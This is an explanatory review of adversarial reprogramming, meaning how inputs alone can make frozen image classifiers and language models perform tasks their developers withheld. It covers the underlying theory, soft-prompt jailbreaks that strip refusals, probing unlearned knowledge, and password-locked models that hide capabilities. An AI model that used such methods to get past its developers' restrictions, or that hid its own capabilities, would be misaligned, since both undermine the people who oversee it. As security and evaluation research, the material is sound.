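# Adversarial reprogramming: using inputs alone to make a frozen model do withheld tasks

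## What adversarial reprogramming is and how a task can be withheld

Adversarial reprogramming is a way of making a trained neural network perform a task its developer never gave it, by changing only the network's inputs and how its outputs are interpreted. The network's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it computes, stay the same, so researchers call the model frozen. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the method with image classifiers, and later work has extended it to text, audio and large language models.

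Developers often want a model to do some tasks and not others. A bank may want its chatbot to discuss only accounts, and a company may train a model to forget dangerous information before publishing it. Most users can't change a model's weights, but they all choose its inputs, so almost any user could get around a restriction that can be bypassed through inputs alone.

### The definition

Let f be a model that takes a large photograph x and returns f(x), one of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. An attacker wants a different function g, on inputs x̃ that need not look anything like x. Elsayed and colleagues have the attacker look for two further functions. The input transformation h_f turns x̃ into something f accepts. The output mapping h_g turns f's answer into an answer to the new task. Both can depend on adjustable numbers θ, and the attacker adjusts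 θ until, as nearly as possible,

h_g(f(h_f(x̃))) = g(x̃).

The learned θ is the adversarial program. It is one fixed change that goes into every input.

Take counting. Here x̃ is a picture 36 pixels wide containing between one and ten white squares. The input transformation pastes it into the middle of an image 299 pixels wide and fills the border with a learned pattern of colours. The output mapping is a lookup table that the attacker fixes in advance and that has no logic to it: "white shark" means three squares, "ostrich" means ten. To find the border, the attacker takes pictures whose counts are known and minimises

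−log P(h_g(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²,

where X is the combined image, y the true count, and W the border's adjustable numbers. The first term falls as the classifier gives more probability to the label that stands for the right count. The second, weighted by λ, keeps W small so that the program doesn't overfit. (In this expression h_g runs backwards, from the new answer to the old labels, which makes no difference with a fixed table.) Each step needs the gradient, meaning the direction in which to nudge every border pixel to lower the total, and the attacker gets it by computing back through the frozen network. Once the search is over the attacker's share of the work is tiny: paste, submit, look up the label.

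Elsayed and colleagues allow h_f to be any consistent transformation between the two formats. Read literally, that includes a program that counts the squares itself and then sends the classifier a photograph of the class assigned to that count, such as an ostrich. The equation would hold even though the model had done none of the counting. So a reprogramming result is evidence that the model did the task only when the input transformation and output mapping are too simple to do it by themselves.

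### Prompts as programs

In the survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) write the same idea as O ∘ f ∘ I, where I manipulates the input, f is the frozen model and O aligns the output. They argue that three research communities had been studying cases of this formula under different names. The first case, model reprogramming, is the method just described. The second, prompt tuning, does the equivalent for language models, which begin by converting each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. It learns a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that goes in front of the converted text and need not correspond to any words. The third is ordinary prompting, which uses a hard prompt of instructions or worked examples written in plain tokens. A language model that already writes its answer in the desired form needs no output mapping.

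Ye and colleagues see this as mostly good news. Fine-tuning, which means further training that changes the weights, gets expensive as models grow, whereas the size of an adversarial program depends mainly on the new task's inputs and outputs. When they adapt an image model to classify satellite pictures, reprogramming trains fewer numbers than most ways of fine-tuning the same model. Research on benign uses is active. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) treats reprogramming as a way for customers to adapt models they can reach only through a service, and *ReproMIA* (2026) uses it to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. But Ye and colleagues also list the evasion of safeguards as an unsolved problem, and they suspect that changing inputs won't be enough for tasks that call for entirely new skills.

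Their formula allows the manipulation to act on layers inside the network and the output mapping to be a trained matrix. But someone who writes into hidden layers controls more than the inputs, and training a new classifier on a frozen network's outputs is close to what engineers did long before anyone spoke of reprogramming. A narrower reading that excludes both is more useful for judging restrictions.

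### Neighbouring attacks and older relatives

Reprogramming came out of research on adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes these as inputs that stay similar to an original sample but change the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. An attack on a single picture produces one wrong answer. Some perturbations work on many pictures, such as a printed patch that makes classifiers report a toaster, but the answer is always "toaster". With an adversarial program, the model's answers vary with the input and are correct for the new task, and the attacker doesn't need to know them beforehand. The program also doesn't have to be small or invisible.

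A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Vassilev, presenting NIST's taxonomy, classes this as misuse, which means deliberately getting round a system owner's technical restrictions. A typical jailbreak is designed to produce one forbidden output, but some use a single sequence for many requests, which makes them harder to distinguish from reprogramming. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained one soft prompt against a whole set of harmful instructions by minimising the average loss over the set. Mathematically, this is the same kind of search as finding the border that makes an image classifier count squares. But a chatbot can already follow the instructions, so the soft prompt only has to get past a refusal, whereas the image classifier had never counted anything.

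Transfer learning also reuses a network for a new task, but it allows the network's weights to change. An attacker in the usual security setting cannot change them.

Elsayed and colleagues identify two older, related ideas from outside machine learning. One is parasitic computing, which dates from 2001 and gets other people's computers to work on a problem by sending them ordinary network messages, without breaking into them. Web servers check incoming data against a checksum and discard whatever fails. The sender can therefore compose messages that pass the check only if they encode a correct solution to a logic puzzle, and see which ones get a reply.

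The other idea related to adversarial reprogramming is the "weird machine". In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) use the term for an unexpected computer inside a target system, built from pieces of the target's own code and programmed through crafted inputs. They regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the system can perform a computation people had thought impossible for it. Adversarial reprogramming is more limited, since the attacker never gains control of the host machine, but the same reasoning applies. One working program refutes the claim that a model can't do a task, but even a hundred failed attempts don't prove the claim.

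### Absent, suppressed and out of scope

A developer can withhold a task in three quite different ways, and an attacker faces a different problem with each.

The task may be absent, meaning that the model never learned it. Elsayed and colleagues imagine someone taking the classifier that an online photo service uses to recognise what is in people's pictures, and making it solve captchas to open spam accounts. The classifier was never trained on captchas, so a successful attack has to rely on features the network learned for other purposes.

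A withheld task may be suppressed, meaning that the model learned it and more training then hid it. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2, Meta's openly published language model, that had gone through extra training, called unlearning, to make it forget Harry Potter. Before unlearning, the model could answer questions about the books. An attacker wants to know whether the model still contains the answers.

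A task may also be withheld because it is out of scope. For example, an airline's chatbot might run on a general language model that has been instructed to discuss only flights. The model could write a passable school essay on the French Revolution, and only a few lines of instruction and perhaps a filter prevent it from doing so.

These labels describe a model's history and surroundings, so someone who sees only its answers may be unable to tell which label applies. A model never trained on Harry Potter and one trained to withhold what it knows about the books can give the same blank reply. The categories also overlap in the captcha case, because the photo service's owner would presumably forbid the task even if the classifier turned out to be good at it.

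### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They also defined what it means for a capability to be hidden. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. Their example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the model would then only have to look words up. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor if a prompt that works exists but they don't know it.

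In these terms, an out-of-scope task is one the model possesses. A suppressed task is one it no longer exhibits but may still possess, and Greenblatt and colleagues point to growing evidence that many unlearning techniques only hide what they were meant to remove. They also accept that it is difficult to show that a model does *not* possess a task, since someone could always find a better prompt, and the same asymmetry applies to weird machines.

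The definition is hard to apply to absent tasks. The border in the counting example contains about 264,000 adjustable numbers, which the attacker set using pictures with known counts. It is unclear whether that is a reasonable prompt or a dictionary. A learned program carries information about the task, and its size alone doesn't reveal how much the model contributes. It helps to run the same search, as a control, on a comparable model that certainly never learned the task and measure how well the resulting program performs. Schwinn and colleagues took a related precaution with Harry Potter. They optimised their soft prompts towards an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer, so a correct answer could not have come from the target text.

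### What the attacker can reach

Attackers who change only inputs still differ greatly in strength. The weakest has query-only access to someone else's service, which means sending text and seeing only the outputs. Because text is made of discrete tokens, a word can't be moved slightly in a promising direction, so the attacker has to search by trial and error.

Someone who can upload images or audio to a service also has query-only access, but with far finer control over the input. NIST notes that gradient methods apply directly to images because pixel values vary almost continuously. The service doesn't reveal its gradients, so the attacker has to estimate them from many queries or use those of a similar model. Ranking this attacker above the first is a rule of thumb, since a given model may respond less to pictures than to words.

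The strongest runs the model personally and feeds it learned vectors. This is full access: the attacker can compute gradients through the network but still changes nothing except the input. Schwinn and colleagues repeat the update

e ← e − α · sign(∇L(F(x‖e), y)),

in which x is the request after conversion to vectors, e the learned vectors joined onto it, y the response the attacker wants, L the mismatch between that and what the model F predicts, and α the step size. They put no limit on how far e may drift from the vectors of real words.

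The model turns every text prompt into vectors, so an attacker with full access can submit anything a typist can, as well as vectors that no text produces. A restriction that no soft prompt could break would therefore also hold against typed text. A soft prompt that succeeds is much weaker evidence about typed attacks, because a typist may have no way of producing anything like it. A failed search for a soft prompt doesn't show that none exists, since the search may have been poor. Much of the evidence in the literature is about the strongest attacker because reprogramming typically assumes access to gradients, as *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) observes in comparing it with a newer black-box attack.

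Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly exclude what people could do this way from their notion of possessing a capability. An input-only test is still worth running on an open model. Schwinn and colleagues found that their attack removed a model's refusals at least as successfully as fine-tuning, with less compute. More importantly, when fine-tuning brings back a forgotten skill, it isn't always clear whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it again. An input-only attack leaves the weights unchanged, so it shows more clearly what was already in them, provided the input doesn't itself supply the missing knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues call this use of an attack "interrogation".

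### Measuring how much comes back

For suppressed and out-of-scope tasks there is a natural yardstick, the recovery fraction:

(score under attack − restricted score) / (original score − restricted score).

A recovery fraction of zero means the attack achieved nothing, and one means it undid the restriction completely. Suppose a model scored 65% on a multiple-choice test, fell to 27% after unlearning, and reaches 46% under attack. The attack recovered 19 of the 38 percentage points lost, so the recovery fraction is one half.

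The recovery fraction can be misleading if it is reported without the chance level. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25%. Suppose the restricted model scores 5% because it declines to answer most questions, and an attack gets it to pick letters at random. Its score rises to 25%, and the recovery fraction is 20/60, so a third of the capability appears to have returned even though the model has shown no knowledge. The fraction is also unreliable when the gap between the original and restricted scores is small. If those scores are 30% and 26%, a two-point fluctuation looks like half a recovery.

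The success rate expected by chance also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Schwinn and colleagues count a question as recovered if the right answer appears at least once among the responses they collect, which is sensible because one correct response is enough to reveal the information. They ask open questions, where a blind guess seldom succeeds. But on a four-option test, ten independent guesses would include the right letter 94% of the time, so the baseline has to allow as many attempts as the attack.

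An absent task has no original score to recover, so the fraction recovered is undefined. The remaining measure is accuracy compared with chance, which is 10% for counting one to ten squares if every count is equally common.

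## Theory for classifiers: when changing the input is enough

Whether an adversarial program can succeed depends on how the frozen model combines the program with the data. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives an attacker very few ways to change what the model does.

Suppose a linear model takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (dark) or 1 (lit), and a third pixel θ that the attacker controls. It computes

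2x₁ − x₂ + θ

and returns "cat" if the result is negative and "dog" if it isn't. The attacker wants to use it to find out whether the second pixel is lit. When θ is zero, the four possible pictures score −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the second pixel is lit in the ones that score −1 and 1. Changing θ moves all four scores up or down together. Lit and unlit pictures alternate along the scale, so wherever the dividing line falls, and whichever way round the attacker reads "cat" and "dog", at least one picture in four comes out wrong. A linear model with different weights could do the task perfectly, but the attacker can't change the weights.

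Elsayed and colleagues give the general version. If v_x holds the weights on the data x̃ and v_θ the weights on the program θ, the output is v_x·x̃ + v_θ·θ. The program adds only the constant v_θ·θ, known as a bias. It can push the model towards one answer for every input, but it can't change how much each part of the data counts.

Now let the same numbers pass through two hidden units of a kind common in image classifiers. Each applies the ReLU function ψ(u) = max(u, 0), which turns negative values into zero, and the model computes

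ψ(2x₁ + θ) − ψ(x₂).

With θ at zero, the four scores are the same as before. With θ at −2, the unit that receives x₁ outputs zero whether that pixel is dark or lit, so the score becomes −x₂ and "cat" now means that the second pixel is lit. The attacker has still only added a constant, but adding it inside a unit that can switch off removes x₁ from the calculation. Deep networks contain many thousands of such units.

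Even linear models are not fully protected, because the argument assumes that the attacker adds something to the data or places something beside it. If the attacker swaps the two pixels before submitting them, the linear score becomes 2x₂ − x₁ + θ, and with θ = −0.5, it is positive exactly when the second pixel is lit. A developer relying on linearity would therefore also have to control how users arrange their data, and the model would be too weak for most image or language work.

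### One program for every input

A single program has to serve every input of the new task, and a change that helps with one input may hurt with another. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails, and How to Tell*, built an analysis around this conflict after an attack failed unexpectedly. They could get AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, to read handwritten Arabic numerals, but not a small network that already read handwritten Chinese numerals.

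Their analysis approximates the loss, which is the quantity the attacker is trying to lower, by a straight line. For input i, the gradient g_i records how fast the loss would rise as each program pixel increased. Averaging over all the inputs gives g, and a program δ changes the average loss by about δ·g. Since each pixel can only range from −1 to 1, the best choice is to move every pixel to whichever limit lowers the loss. The total reduction is then

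‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|,

where d is the number of program pixels. If the average gradient over three pixels is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the best program is (−1, 1, −1) and the loss falls by 0.8. More pixels add more terms to the sum. The terms are also larger when the gradients of different inputs agree, because disagreements cancel in the average.

Zheng and colleagues measure agreement, which they call alignment, by dividing ‖g‖₁ by the average of the individual values ‖g_i‖₁. The result runs from 0 for complete cancellation to 1 for none. It falls below 1 when two inputs require opposite changes to the same pixel. Zheng and colleagues conclude that gradients at right angles are enough to avoid cancellation, because (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) have an alignment of 1, but (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles and have an alignment of one half. In a two-class linear model, inputs from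 different classes always require opposite changes, because every gradient is a multiple of v_θ, with one sign for one class and the opposite sign for the other. In a balanced task, much of the average therefore tends to cancel.

They tested the idea on fourteen combinations of network, original training and new task. Every new task had ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. For each combination, they optimised a frame around the new images using 5,000 examples and measured accuracy on another 1,000. EfficientNet is a newer image network than AlexNet, CWNet is the small network that had resisted reprogramming, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

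| Original training | New task | Networks | Accuracy after reprogramming | Alignment after reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Chinese numerals | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 97–98% | 19–21% |
| ImageNet photographs | Arabic numerals | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 90–91% | 19–20% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46% | 11% |
| Arabic numerals | Chinese numerals | AlexNet, CWNet | 45–49% | 9–14% |
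| Chinese numerals | Arabic numerals | AlexNet, CWNet | 19–22% | 5% |
| None (random weights) | Either set of numerals | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 9–29% | 3–6% |

Across the fourteen, accuracy and alignment after reprogramming had a correlation of 0.98. Similarity between the old and new tasks made no visible difference. EfficientNet, trained on photographs, labelled 5.3% of the Chinese numerals correctly before reprogramming and 98.1% afterwards. The number of program pixels mattered, though less than alignment. AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic numerals rose from 76.5% with the smallest frame to 90.1% with the largest.

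The correlation is of limited use to a developer who wants to know how exposed a model is before anyone attacks it, because alignment measured before optimisation had no significant correlation with accuracy. The two networks trained on Chinese numerals started with the highest alignment, above 92%, and finished at about 5%. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, call the correlation after optimisation unsurprising and don't see how anyone could use it to predict success. Alignment may also rise because the attack has succeeded. Once a program handles most inputs correctly, their gradients shrink towards zero and the few remaining errors dominate the average, and a few gradients cancel less than thousands do.

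The straight-line approximation is doubtful here because it is most reliable for small changes, whereas these programs push pixels to their limits. It also leaves out the interaction between program and data that reprogramming needs. The experiments are probably more useful to a developer than the formula. Training a model on something unrelated gave no protection. Small networks were hard to reprogram, as were large ones trained only on small, simple datasets, but a developer who needs a capable model can rarely choose either. The failures may also be due as much to the search for a program as to the network, and this turned out to be largely true for networks with random weights.

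### Networks with random weights

Elsayed and colleagues had also mostly failed to reprogram untrained networks. Englert and Lazić proved that it is possible in at least one simple setting. Their network has two layers and computes

N(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x),

with d inputs and k hidden neurons. Each w_j is a list of random numbers, and each a_j is +1/√k or −1/√k at random. The new task is to tell apart noisy copies of two opposite patterns. A pattern φ gives every pixel a plus or a minus sign. One class consists of copies of φ and the other of copies of −φ, and in each copy every sign flips with probability ½ − τ. If τ is 0.1, about 40% of the pixels are wrong. A single pixel then says little about the class, but hundreds together settle it.

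By chance, some neurons help with this task. They respond more strongly to copies of φ and raise the score, or respond more strongly to copies of −φ and lower it. The other neurons do the reverse, and the two groups roughly cancel. Englert and Lazić construct a program that adds nothing to the signal entering a helpful neuron, but adds a large negative number to the signal entering an unhelpful one, which switches it off much as θ = −2 switched off a unit in the earlier example. Choosing what to add at each of k neurons means solving k equations, with the program's d pixels as the unknowns. Random weights make the equations independent, so a solution exists if k is no greater than d. This is why the theorem requires the hidden layer to be no wider than the input.

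Under that condition, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, provided two other quantities grow slowly enough. The length of the data vectors must grow more slowly than d/√k, or the data would overwhelm the negative numbers. The difficulty of the task, 1/τ, must grow more slowly than √k, so that there are enough neurons to average out the noise.

The proof builds the program from the network's weights and the pattern φ, so it assumes an attacker with full access. It doesn't show that a gradient search would find the same program. Real classifiers also don't meet its assumptions. They have many layers, and the width condition often fails at the first layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that layer turns about 150,000 numbers into about 800,000.

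Englert and Lazić therefore ran experiments on six real architectures, and these depended on batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a recorded mean from the signals passing through it and divides by a recorded measure of their spread. Training normally fills in these records, but in an untrained network they keep default values that make the layer do nothing. Englert and Lazić filled them in by passing 50 images of random noise through each network once, without changing the random weights, and then froze everything. They blended each handwritten digit into a program of the same size, with the digit making up about 4.6% of the mixture, and optimised the program on 60,000 examples. Accuracy on new digits ranged from 72.0% to 91.8%, and five of the six architectures exceeded 88%.

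Zheng and colleagues had reached only 11.8% with an untrained EfficientNet on the same digits. Batch normalisation may not explain all of the difference, since blending and a larger training set may also have contributed. Even so, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so a developer can't assume that a task as easy as reading digits is out of reach because the model was never trained on anything related. Each program had at least 150,000 adjustable numbers, and their success confirms that programs this large can work on a model with no relevant training.

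### Training that makes reprogramming fail

Training can also make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić consider the same two-layer design without the width condition. They train it on data in which any two examples of the same class have a positive inner product and any two from different classes have a zero or negative one. They assume suitable starting weights and training that continues forever in infinitesimal steps. In the limit, every neuron either shrinks to zero relative to the others or lines up with one of two directions, v₊ and v₋, one for each class. A program therefore has far less variety in the neurons it can switch on and off than it would in a random network.

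If the pattern φ of the new task lies on the wrong side of the difference v₊ − v₋, meaning at more than a right angle to it, no program can achieve an accuracy above

½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos²α),

where α is the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋. With 10,000 pixels, τ at 0.1 and cos α at −0.2, the limit is 50.02%, which is no better than a coin toss. But the result depends heavily on the angle. A pattern chosen at random would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in size, and the limit is then 99%, which rules out hardly anything.

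The theorem also assumes that the matching of the model's labels to the new classes is fixed in advance. An attacker who already knows φ can swap the two labels, which puts the pattern on the right side and removes the limit. A developer therefore couldn't use this as a defence, even setting aside the unusual data and the endless training. The theorem is interesting because it proves that a trained network can be less flexible than a random one. Englert and Lazić leave an experimental test of the effect to future work.

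### Counting what an attacker can reach

One way to analyse an attack without looking inside the model is to count the results an attacker could get from it. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) does this for models that return only a label, with no scores or probabilities.

Suppose an attacker has three pictures and two programs. The model labels the pictures cat, cat, dog with program A and cat, dog, dog with program B. These are the reachable source labels. The attacker then chooses whether "cat" means yes or no, and does the same for "dog", which gives four relabelings for each program and at most 2 × 4 = 8 sets of answers. Both programs can produce "all yes" and "all no", so only six sets are different. Three pictures have eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and the two out of reach are "yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, no". To get either, the attacker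 would need a program that makes the model give the first and third pictures the same label and the second a different one.

In general, the number of answer patterns is likewise at most the number of reachable label patterns times the largest number of relabelings that any one label pattern allows. Only labels that appear in a pattern count toward its number of relabelings. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible relabelings for a yes-or-no task, but if the new inputs produce only five labels, only 2⁵ = 32 of those relabelings give different results.

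This count limits how far luck can mislead the attacker. Someone who tries every combination of input transformation and output mapping, and keeps the one that does best on n labelled examples, may have picked one that merely happens to suit those examples. The estimation error is the gap between its true error rate and that of the best combination available. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no greater than

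4√6 · √[(log R + log H + log(1/δ)) / n],

where R is the largest number of reachable label patterns on 2n inputs and H the largest number of relabelings of any one pattern.

Ye, Chen and Liu tested the theory on two kinds of network that read upright handwritten digits and returned only the digit. The new task was to say whether a digit lying on its side was odd or even. The attacker could turn each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and could assign "odd" or "even" to the ten labels in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. With only 50 labelled examples, every run found the correct rotation, and the error rates were 0.98% and 0.58%. The attacker needed both the rotation and the free choice of labels. Attackers who couldn't rotate the images got 35–40% wrong even with 3,200 examples. Those who could, but had to split the digits at a single threshold such as "five and above", got 34–36% wrong.

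The same attack on untrained networks had error rates of 44% and 51%, not far from guessing. It could only combine one of four rotations with one of 1,024 relabelings, and none of those 4,096 combinations can recognize a digit by itself. Englert and Lazić succeeded with random weights, but their programs had 150,000 or more adjustable numbers, which gave far more scope to build a digit classifier out of random parts. An attack with few free choices is therefore much better evidence about what a model has learned.

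The bound is numerically very loose. It requires about 434,000 examples to guarantee an estimation error below five percentage points with 95% confidence in the rotated-digit task, whereas 50 were enough in practice. For programs that an attacker adds to the input of a ReLU network, the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to both the number of adjustable values and the network's depth, which makes the bound far too loose to be useful for a program the size of an image border.

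Ye, Chen and Liu also prove a lower limit that matches the bound, but only for a family of two-class tasks that they constructed for the purpose. On the hardest tasks in that family, no learning method can manage with substantially fewer examples than the count implies. A real withheld task may be far easier, as telling odd digits from even ones was, so the bound doesn't show that an attacker with few examples must fail.

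More examples are no help if none of the available combinations does the task well. Ye, Chen and Liu show that the error remaining, beyond what even an ideal predictor would make, is exactly

the minimum over input transformations of (information lost in the source labels + cost of a limited output mapping).

Information is lost when the model gives the same label to inputs that need different answers, because no relabeling can then separate them. The output mapping is limited when the labels separate the inputs but none of the attacker's permitted lookup tables can turn those labels into the right answers, as with the single threshold. In a synthetic test with sixteen inputs in eight pairs, Ye, Chen and Liu produced a 50% error rate both ways, once by merging each pair under one label and once by keeping all sixteen labels but forcing a wrong answer for one member of each pair.

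Of the two causes, only lost information can keep a task out of an attacker's reach. The output mapping runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker can replace a limited mapping with a better table. The information has to be lost under every input transformation the attacker could try, since the attacker will choose whichever preserves the most. Returning fewer, broader labels would help the developer, but legitimate users would also get less detail.

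Many real services return probabilities or text. The division of the remaining error still applies in a modified form to models that reveal numerical scores, but the bound on estimation error doesn't automatically apply. The explicit growth rates also don't cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their smooth operations lack the piecewise-linear structure that the proof requires.

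### Better models may be easier to reprogram

*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines how the quality of the frozen model affects the attack. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of similarities between examples. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of the model's output for two examples, taken with respect to the adjustable numbers. The entry is large when a training step that changes the output for one example also changes the output for the other. In an extremely wide network, this table hardly changes during training, and a formula based on it gives the final model. In reprogramming, the adjustable numbers are those of the input transformation and the output mapping, and the table is the sum of two parts, one for each.

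From this they derive a limit on the error that remains on the attacker's own training examples:

error ≤ σ/(σ + λ) × (average squared size of the target answers),

where λ is the table's smallest eigenvalue and σ is a constant that controls how strongly training favours simple solutions. A tiny λ means that the attacker can barely adjust some combination of outputs independently of the rest. With σ at 1, a λ of 9 limits the error to 10% of its maximum, while a λ of 0.1 guarantees only 91%.

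Under further assumptions, λ has a lower bound that rises with the smallest eigenvalue of the frozen model's kernel on its original data. The same eigenvalue limits the model's error on its original task. Improving a model at its original task may therefore also make it easier to reprogram.

The result gives conditions under which reprogramming must succeed on the training examples, but reprogramming may also succeed without them. It therefore doesn't imply that a poor model is safe, and random networks that can be reprogrammed don't contradict it. The result requires the reprogrammed network to be extremely wide and the frozen model to behave like a kernel method itself. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that one of their assumptions, about how well the input transformation exposes the frozen model's features, can't be checked in practice.

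Their experiments partly support the theory. They trained networks of increasing depth on ten ImageNet classes and reprogrammed them for other ten-class image tasks. They report that the original loss and the new loss fell together in VGG and ResNet networks, but not in plain convolutional networks. The ResNet evidence looks weak, since the new loss rose slightly with depth in one of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, from 1.49 to 1.54.

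The choice of input transformation made a much larger difference. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 7% and 16%, close to chance, with a learned border like the one in the square-counting attack, but reached 38–48% with a fully connected layer in front of the frozen model. But that layer has more than five million adjustable weights, so it may have done part of the classifying itself.

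## Theory for transformers: what a prompt can and cannot change

An attacker can reprogram a ReLU network by switching some of its units off. In a transformer, however, a prompt can affect how the model handles other tokens only through attention. Attention layers move information between tokens, and small networks called MLPs then process each token's vector separately.

### What one added vector does

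Let x₁ to x_p be the vectors for a piece of text. At each position i, an attention head gives every position j a score, x_iᵀHx_j, where H is a fixed matrix. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

A_ij = exp(x_iᵀHx_j) / [exp(x_iᵀHx₁) + … + exp(x_iᵀHx_p)],

and outputs the weighted average

t_i = A_i1 Vx₁ + … + A_ip Vx_p.

The second fixed matrix, V, determines what each token contributes. In a left-to-right model, the sums stop at position i.

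Now put one learned vector s in front of the text. This adds exp(x_iᵀHs) to the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top alone. If a_i is the share of attention that goes to s, every old weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a_i, and the new output is

(1 − a_i) t_i + a_i Vs.

Suppose the exponentials for three words are 6, 3 and 1, so their attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the words contribute 10, 20 and 40, the output is 16. Adding a learned vector whose exponential is 10 gives that vector half the attention and reduces the words' weights to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If the vector contributes 100, the output is 58. A different vector could move the output almost anywhere, but none could give the third word more weight than the first.

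In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived general limits from this formula. At the first attention layer, a prefix can't change the relative attention among the content tokens. A single prefix vector can only move the output towards the fixed point Vs, and the content affects only how far. With n vectors, what they add to the output lies in a space of at most n dimensions. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change H and V.

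Their analysis covers prefix-tuning, a method from *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) that adds learned vectors at every layer, so the attacker controls more than the inputs. Soft prompts and typed prompts are special cases. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that in a left-to-right model, a soft prompt acts like a fixed prefix at every layer, because the text that follows cannot affect the prompt's positions. In a model that reads in both directions, this stops being true from the second layer on.

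It can also fail when the attacker's vectors come after the text, because they then take in information from the text. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such suffixes are more powerful. This matters for security because the soft-prompt attack of Schwinn and colleagues appends its vectors to the request.

### Tasks the model had and hadn't seen

The rule about relative attention is exact only at the first layer. Later layers receive content vectors that the prefix has already shifted, so their scores change too. Petrov and colleagues derive the change for two attention layers with nothing between them. The second layer's score for a pair of tokens becomes the original score scaled down, plus a constant and two terms that each depend on only one token's content. Fine-tuning can also change how the two tokens' contents interact.

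"When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?" concludes that a prompt can bring out skills a model already has, and combine them, but can't teach a task that needs a new attention pattern. The paper tests this on very small transformers trained on lists of ten digits. One, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort digits in ascending order and got 91% of lists entirely right. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order reached 85%, while training a one-vector prefix for the same task reached 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and it still did so with the prefix in place.

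Another one-layer model, with four heads, was trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model trained the same way, a prefix of ten vectors produced a combination the model had not been trained on, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix of the same length reached only 1% accuracy on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list, so that 5, 2, 5 becomes 2, 1, 2.

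A shortage of adjustable values doesn't fully explain the counting failure. Petrov and colleagues compared a twelve-vector prefix with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to a model's weight matrices. With the same number of adjustable values, LoRA reached 92% and the prefix scored 0%. They applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so H and V stayed the same in every attention layer. The model could evidently count without new attention matrices, but it needed changes to the vectors entering later layers that training a prefix had failed to produce.

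*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also questions whether fixed attention explains why prefixes underperform. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed attention patterns significantly but still performed badly. It suggests that the prefix and the input compete for attention, so a short prefix has little influence on a long input, and a long prefix crowds the input out. This evidence needn't contradict the first-layer formula, because a prefix that takes half the attention changes the overall pattern even if the ratios among the content tokens stay the same. But it does weaken the case for using that formula to infer what a whole model can learn.

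Petrov and colleagues inferred that when adversarial prompts defeat a model's safety training, the training must have masked the unwanted skills without removing them. That would make prompts a good way to find suppressed tasks. The inference depends on the claim that a prompt can't supply the skill itself. Their evidence for this in deep networks is that they searched for such a prompt on toy problems and didn't find one. They acknowledge they don't know how far these limits apply to large models.

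### Transformers designed to follow any prompt

Other theorems appear to support the opposite conclusion. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, consider functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another of the same length. Given an error tolerance and a limit on how steeply the functions may vary, they construct a single transformer that can approximate every function within that limit. Each function has a suitable soft prompt, and all these prompts have the same length. The error is within the tolerance on average over inputs.

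The construction rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and assigns each function its own prompt. If the input and output are single numbers rounded to ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ functions, and a prompt of ten rounded numbers is enough to pick one. The transformer's weights encode all of these functions, so a smaller tolerance requires a deeper network.

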